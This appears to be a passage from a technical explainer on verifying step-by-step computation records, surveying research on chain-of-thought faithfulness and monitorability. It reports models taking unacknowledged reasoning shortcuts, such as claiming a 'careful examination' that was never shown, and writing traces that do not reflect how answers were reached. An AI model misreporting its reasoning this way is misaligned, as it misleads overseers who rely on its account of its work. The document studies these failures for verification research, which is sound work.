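Suppose a record of a thousand cup swaps is complete except that it jumps from the order after swap 400 to the order after swap 700. The verifier can check 700 of the swaps one at a time, as usual. It has to check the other 300 together, by deciding whether the whole sequence turns one recorded order into the next.

### A gap is a word problem

When the record skips k swaps, it still contains the order before the gap, p, and the order after it, q. A table lookup gives the rearrangement that takes p to q. The verifier must then decide whether the product of the k skipped swaps equals this rearrangement, which is the word problem for a list of length k. The rest of the record doesn't help, because it contains nothing about the steps in the gap. If the gap grows in proportion to the whole list, checking it is as hard as it would be without a record.

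The longest gap matters more than the number of missing states. If the 299 states missing from this record were scattered, with no two in a row, each affected comparison would cover only two swaps, and a small table would be enough to check it.

A forger can also hide an inconsistency in a long gap. The forger writes the true orders up to swap 400, then works backwards from the false claim to find an order after swap 700 that leads to that claim, so every comparison outside the gap passes.

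Checking whether the jump is possible helps little, because with three or more swaps in the gap, all 60 orders that pass the odd-or-even test are possible. A verifier that accepts the jump whenever some list of 300 swaps could produce it would therefore accept 59 wrong orders as well as the right one.

He and colleagues apply this argument to *process reward models*, which score the steps of another model's reasoning, often to provide a training signal. A reward model that gives its scores in one pass can grade a list of running products. But if a step omits a long sequential computation, the reward model would have to redo it and lacks the depth to do so. In the extreme case, where the solution contains only its conclusion, He and colleagues argue that any shallow verifier would also be a shallow solver.

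This is right for the cups, by the earlier argument with 120 copies of the verifier, but not for every kind of question. The argument requires a question with few possible answers, such as a yes-or-no question. A shallow verifier can multiply two proposed factors of a large number and compare the result with that number, but there are far too many possible factors to try them all this way.

### A missing swap that no comparison detects

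In the example so far, the verifier can locate the gap, but an omission can also leave no visible trace. Take the earlier list of four swaps, 1–2, 2–5, 3–4 and 1–5, and suppose the generator skips 3–4. Starting from ABCDE, it writes BACDE, BECDA and AECDB. Each order follows from the previous one by a swap on the list, and the swaps come in the right sequence. But the answer is wrong, because applying all four swaps gives AEDCB.

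The soundness proof does not cover this check, since it requires state i to follow from state i − 1 by item i of the true input. The verifier here asked only whether each written transition matched some swap on the list. That question also lets through repeated and misplaced swaps:

| Fault | Swaps applied | Orders after ABCDE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1–2, 2–5, 3–4, 1–5 | BACDE, BECDA, BEDCA, AEDCB |
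| One left out | 1–2, 2–5, 1–5 | BACDE, BECDA, AECDB |
| One repeated | 1–2, 2–5, 3–4, 3–4, 1–5 | BACDE, BECDA, BEDCA, BECDA, AECDB |
| Two exchanged | 2–5, 1–2, 3–4, 1–5 | AECDB, EACDB, EADCB, BADCE |

Counting the swaps would detect the one missing from the record, because the final order has the wrong parity, but would not detect two missing swaps.

The fix is to label each state with the number of the input item that produced it. The verifier checks that the numbers start at 0, rise by one from each state to the next, and end at n. A record that passes uses every item exactly once and in order. The verifier looks up the items and n in its own copy of the input. Without the check on the last number, the generator could stop after three swaps and claim BEDCA as the result. All these tests are local, and an AC0 circuit can check whether one number is one more than another, so the whole verification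 stays in AC0.

A swap such as "1–2" can't serve as a label on its own, because each of the ten possible swaps occurs about a hundred times in a random list of a thousand.

Numbering the states makes an omission easy to detect. Suppose the generator overlooks swap 412 of 1,000. If it numbers the other states correctly, the record jumps from 411 to 413. If it numbers them consecutively, every label from 412 onward is one too low, so the state labelled 412 results from swap 413. About nine in ten of the remaining comparisons then fail, and the record ends at 999.

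When the verifier finds a jump, it can reject the record or carry out the missing swaps itself. A record that leaves out states by design is also safe, as long as the verifier recomputes everything between the written states. The verifier should never accept a jump just because the result looks reasonable.

In *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models*, Jeonghoon Lee had models extract swaps for a program to apply, and used a simpler coverage check. In some runs the models returned numbered lines, and the system asked again if a reply had the wrong number of lines. After a second mismatch, it gave no answer for that document. One small commercial model ran without this check. It misread only 7 of 5,650 pairs, but 27 of its 140 replies had the wrong number of lines. With this model, the system solved at most one of the five documents with 1,000 swaps.

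A count of lines would still miss a reply that left out one line and repeated another, but the numbers would reveal both faults.

### Skipping uncertain events

In a pilot by Lee, the system silently skipped events that it had read with low confidence. The share of inputs with the right final state fell from 80.2% to between 0.5% and 1.5%, close to the 0.8% expected from guessing among the 120 orders.

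Skipping performs so badly because leaving out a swap is always an error, while an uncertain reading may still be correct. If several swaps are missing, their effects cancel only by chance.

Lee's later system never skips an event and then labels the state exact. When it is unsure of an event, it can apply its best guess and mark the state as provisional, or it can keep several possible states. Suppose the cups are in the order BECDA and the third swap is either 3–4 or 3–5. The system keeps both BEDCA and BEADC. After the last swap, 1–5, these become AEDCB and CEADB. If a later observation places cup A first, only AEDCB remains.

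Lee replayed recorded readings that contained 24 errors. A system that always applied its best guess would have had the wrong state at 89,964 positions. A system that kept several candidate states never labelled a wrong state as exact. But without later observations to narrow the candidates, it could not give an exact state at 74% to 99.7% of positions in long inputs.

Leaving out uncertain changes also reduced accuracy in a test where GPT-6.1 Terra tracked what users wanted to book during conversations. The system withheld 1,288 changes, and 1,162 of them would have been correct. The share of cases in which every tracked value was right fell from 61.75% to 50.42%.

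### Random spot checks

A verifier with little time might check only some of the transitions. If one of 1,000 transitions is false and the verifier picks 100 at random, it finds the false one 10% of the time. The verifier would have to check 950 to find it 95% of the time.

If ten transitions are false, the same 100 checks find at least one of them about 65% of the time. Spot checks are therefore useful against a generator that makes many errors, but they offer little protection against a forger, who needs only one false transition, or a good generator that makes a single error.

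Random checks can also miss omissions completely. If the verifier picks from the transitions that the generator wrote, it can never sample a skipped swap. In the record that ends in AECDB, checking all three transitions finds nothing wrong. The verifier should instead pick item numbers from its own list and look up the states before and after each one. It then has the usual 10% chance of picking the missing item. Better still, it can check all the item numbers, which takes little work, and randomly sample only the transitions.

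Sampling reduces the number of comparisons but not their depth, so it has little benefit for a fixed-depth verifier that can run all of them in parallel.

### Missing steps in ordinary reasoning

Most model reasoning is prose, with no numbered list of items to cover. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for skipped arguments in solutions to 215 problems from the Putnam, a difficult university mathematics competition. They kept only solutions with correct answers and used a language model to identify the steps each answer depended on. Another model answered eight yes-or-no questions about each step, such as whether it was an obviously invalid deduction and whether the solution included an acknowledgment of this. The researchers then reviewed the flagged solutions by hand.

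One problem was to find every n for which 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has a solution in positive whole numbers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried one set of values for n = 2, which failed. It then wrote that a careful examination had ruled out every n from 2 upwards. Its answer, n = 1, is correct, but it gave no proof.

The reviewers confirmed such shortcuts in 13 of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 69 correct solutions, and in 5 of 114 when the model reasoned at length first. For DeepSeek R1, another reasoning model from early 2025, they confirmed shortcuts in 2 of 172. These rates are probably too low, because the reviewers saw only shortcuts that had passed the automatic filter.

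Arcuschin and colleagues also had Claude solve the 13 affected problems twice more. Of the 26 new solutions, 17 contained a shortcut. Only 5 of those 17 had the right answer, while 8 of the 9 without a shortcut did. When asked about individual steps in a separate chat, the model often detected the shortcuts. It classified 17 of 21 confirmed shortcut steps as clearly illogical, compared with 88 of about 1,240 other steps.

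Graders that read a whole solution detect fewer missing steps. Madiraju (2026), in *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, deleted a required calculation from solutions to school maths problems and asked four open models whether the answer followed. The models accepted 78% to 99% of these solutions. The largest, with 26 billion parameters, flagged 4.7% of solutions with a missing step and 29.3% of those with an invented fact. Madiraju notes that accepting a solution may be reasonable if a reader can work out the missing step, and the models were not told to check for completeness. A verifier that needs every step should therefore check explicitly for missing ones.

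In another of Madiraju's experiments, a small model had to continue a chain of reasoning after one intermediate number had been deleted or replaced with a plausible but wrong one. The model did better when the number was missing. When the change came late in the chain, it reached the right answer 97.9% of the time with the number missing and 34.5% of the time with a wrong number. When the change came early, the figures were 41.6% and 18.6%.

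People also find omissions hard to notice. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 participants one explanation of a moral judgement about an image and a short text, and asked them whether the reasoning contained an error.

| Explanation | Participants who reported an error |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | 15.5% |
| Missing premise or step | 39.4% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% |
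| Invented detail | 66.3% |

Park and colleagues found that omissions were also the most common fault in six models' unedited explanations of moral judgements, a very different task from tracking cup swaps. On more mechanical tasks, *When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (2026) tested 15 models on more than 55,000 arithmetic procedures and found that failures often coincided with carrying out fewer steps than required.

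Part of the cause may be the text that models learn from, since textbook authors and other experts often leave out what seems obvious to them. *Mind the Gap* (2025) uses the term *thought leap* for a place where a solution omits steps needed to get from one written step to the next. In the paper's experiments, models trained on solutions with steps deleted lost up to 27.83% in accuracy.

They then trained a model to find thought leaps and fill them. Filling the leaps in one dataset raised the average score of an eight-billion-parameter model from 43.87% to 49.74%. For a smaller model, filling detected leaps added 3.39 points, while adding steps at random positions added only 0.64. Filling leaps makes better training data, but it would be a risky way to repair a certificate, because the added steps are a model's predictions. In a cup record, the missing states must come from the actual swaps.

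Prose has no list of input items to number, but Saldivar and Slivinski's rule that every change of state needs a reason plays a similar role. A step fails if its reason covers only part of the change, even if the new state is true and someone could derive it another way. The rule can miss some errors, such as a gradual change in a word's meaning over several steps that each seem acceptable.

### Training models to write less

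Long chains of thought use a lot of compute, so developers train models to shorten them. He and colleagues argue that there is a limit to this shortening on sequential tasks. Training can remove text that a shallow circuit could have produced, but once it removes steps that later steps depend on, accuracy on the affected inputs falls to what the model could achieve without a chain.

In *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested how training a model to write shorter chains of thought affects how well those chains explain its behaviour. They trained three models with four to eight billion parameters, using a fixed length limit, a target length in the prompt, or a reward for chains shorter than other attempts at the same problem. A chain is *faithful* if it reflects how the model reached its answer. Nobody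 can observe this directly, so they measured how much the chain helped other models predict the trained model's answers to similar questions.

Faithfulness fell significantly in 11 of 15 settings, mainly because the trained models gave less consistent answers. Chain length mattered less. One model's faithfulness score fell from 38.4% to 21% when its chains became about 70% shorter, while another's rose from 29.8% to 33.1% with chains 65% shorter. A separate monitor could usually still detect from the chain whether a misleading hint had changed the answer, except when the chains had become much shorter.

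Neither measure tests whether each step follows from the one before, so a short chain could do well on both and still be useless as a certificate.

### Validity and faithfulness

A record is *valid* if it passes every test against the true input. If it is also complete, it proves the answer, however the model arrived at it. The model might have applied the swaps one by one, combined them in a tree, or copied the orders from a program's output.

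The record can't show which of these happened. Only one sequence of orders passes the check for a given starting order and list of swaps, so every successful generator writes the same one. A record with a mistake in it may still be a faithful account of how the model went wrong.

Several experiments have found correct answers alongside invalid reasoning. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to find paths through mazes. Before giving a path, the models wrote out the steps of A\*, a standard search algorithm that keeps one list of squares to explore and another of squares it has finished with. A program replayed each written step on these two lists and rejected the trace if any step broke the algorithm's rules.

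The researchers also trained models on swapped traces, so that each maze came with the search steps for a different one. These are the results on new mazes of the kind each model trained on:

| Mazes | Training traces | Correct paths | Valid traces among correct paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without loops | Matching | 79.9% | 97.7% |
| Without loops | Swapped | 83.3% | 0% |
| With loops | Matching | 56.2% | 81.1% |
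| With loops | Swapped | 89.1% | 0% |

On mazes without loops, a model trained to give only the path was right 10% of the time. Models that also wrote a trace did much better, even when the trace belonged to another maze. The models with these swapped traces did not find the path by carrying out the search they wrote down.

Validity also fell on harder problems. In a test with less training data, 87.9% of correct paths had valid traces at familiar lengths, but only 51.8% did on the hardest mazes.

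Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct paths did not reliably make traces more valid. On mazes with loops, it raised the share of correct paths from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of correct paths that had valid traces fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025) argues that this is unsurprising, because such training usually rewards only the final answer.

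In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on artificial school maths problems. Each sentence of a trace computes one quantity, and the checker has a record of which earlier quantities it depends on. The models trained only on valid traces for problems with up to 15 operations.

| Operations | Correct answers | Invalid traces among correct answers |
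|---|---|---|
| 15 | 98.8% | 0.5% |
| 20 | 83.3% | 7.5% |
| 23 | 58.0% | 31.6% |

On the hardest problems, 51.2% of these invalid traces had correct form and arithmetic, but nearly all of those used a wrong quantity. For example, a step might add the number of manatees in a marsh when it should add the number of glands in each manatee. If both numbers are 21, the total is still right. A verifier can find this error only by comparing the trace with the problem.

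Swapped traces did not help here, unlike in the mazes. Models trained on them correctly answered 19.9% of problems with 15 operations, compared with 24.7% for a model that wrote no trace. Scrambling only part of each training trace did less damage. When about the first tenth of the sentences were scrambled, models wrote no traces that passed the checker but did as well as models trained on clean traces. Puduppully and colleagues caution that a model that writes an invalid trace may still have done useful reasoning internally.

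Their checker is also incomplete. It tests which quantities a step uses and whether the arithmetic is right, but not whether the step should have added or multiplied them, so a trace can pass and still lead to a wrong answer.
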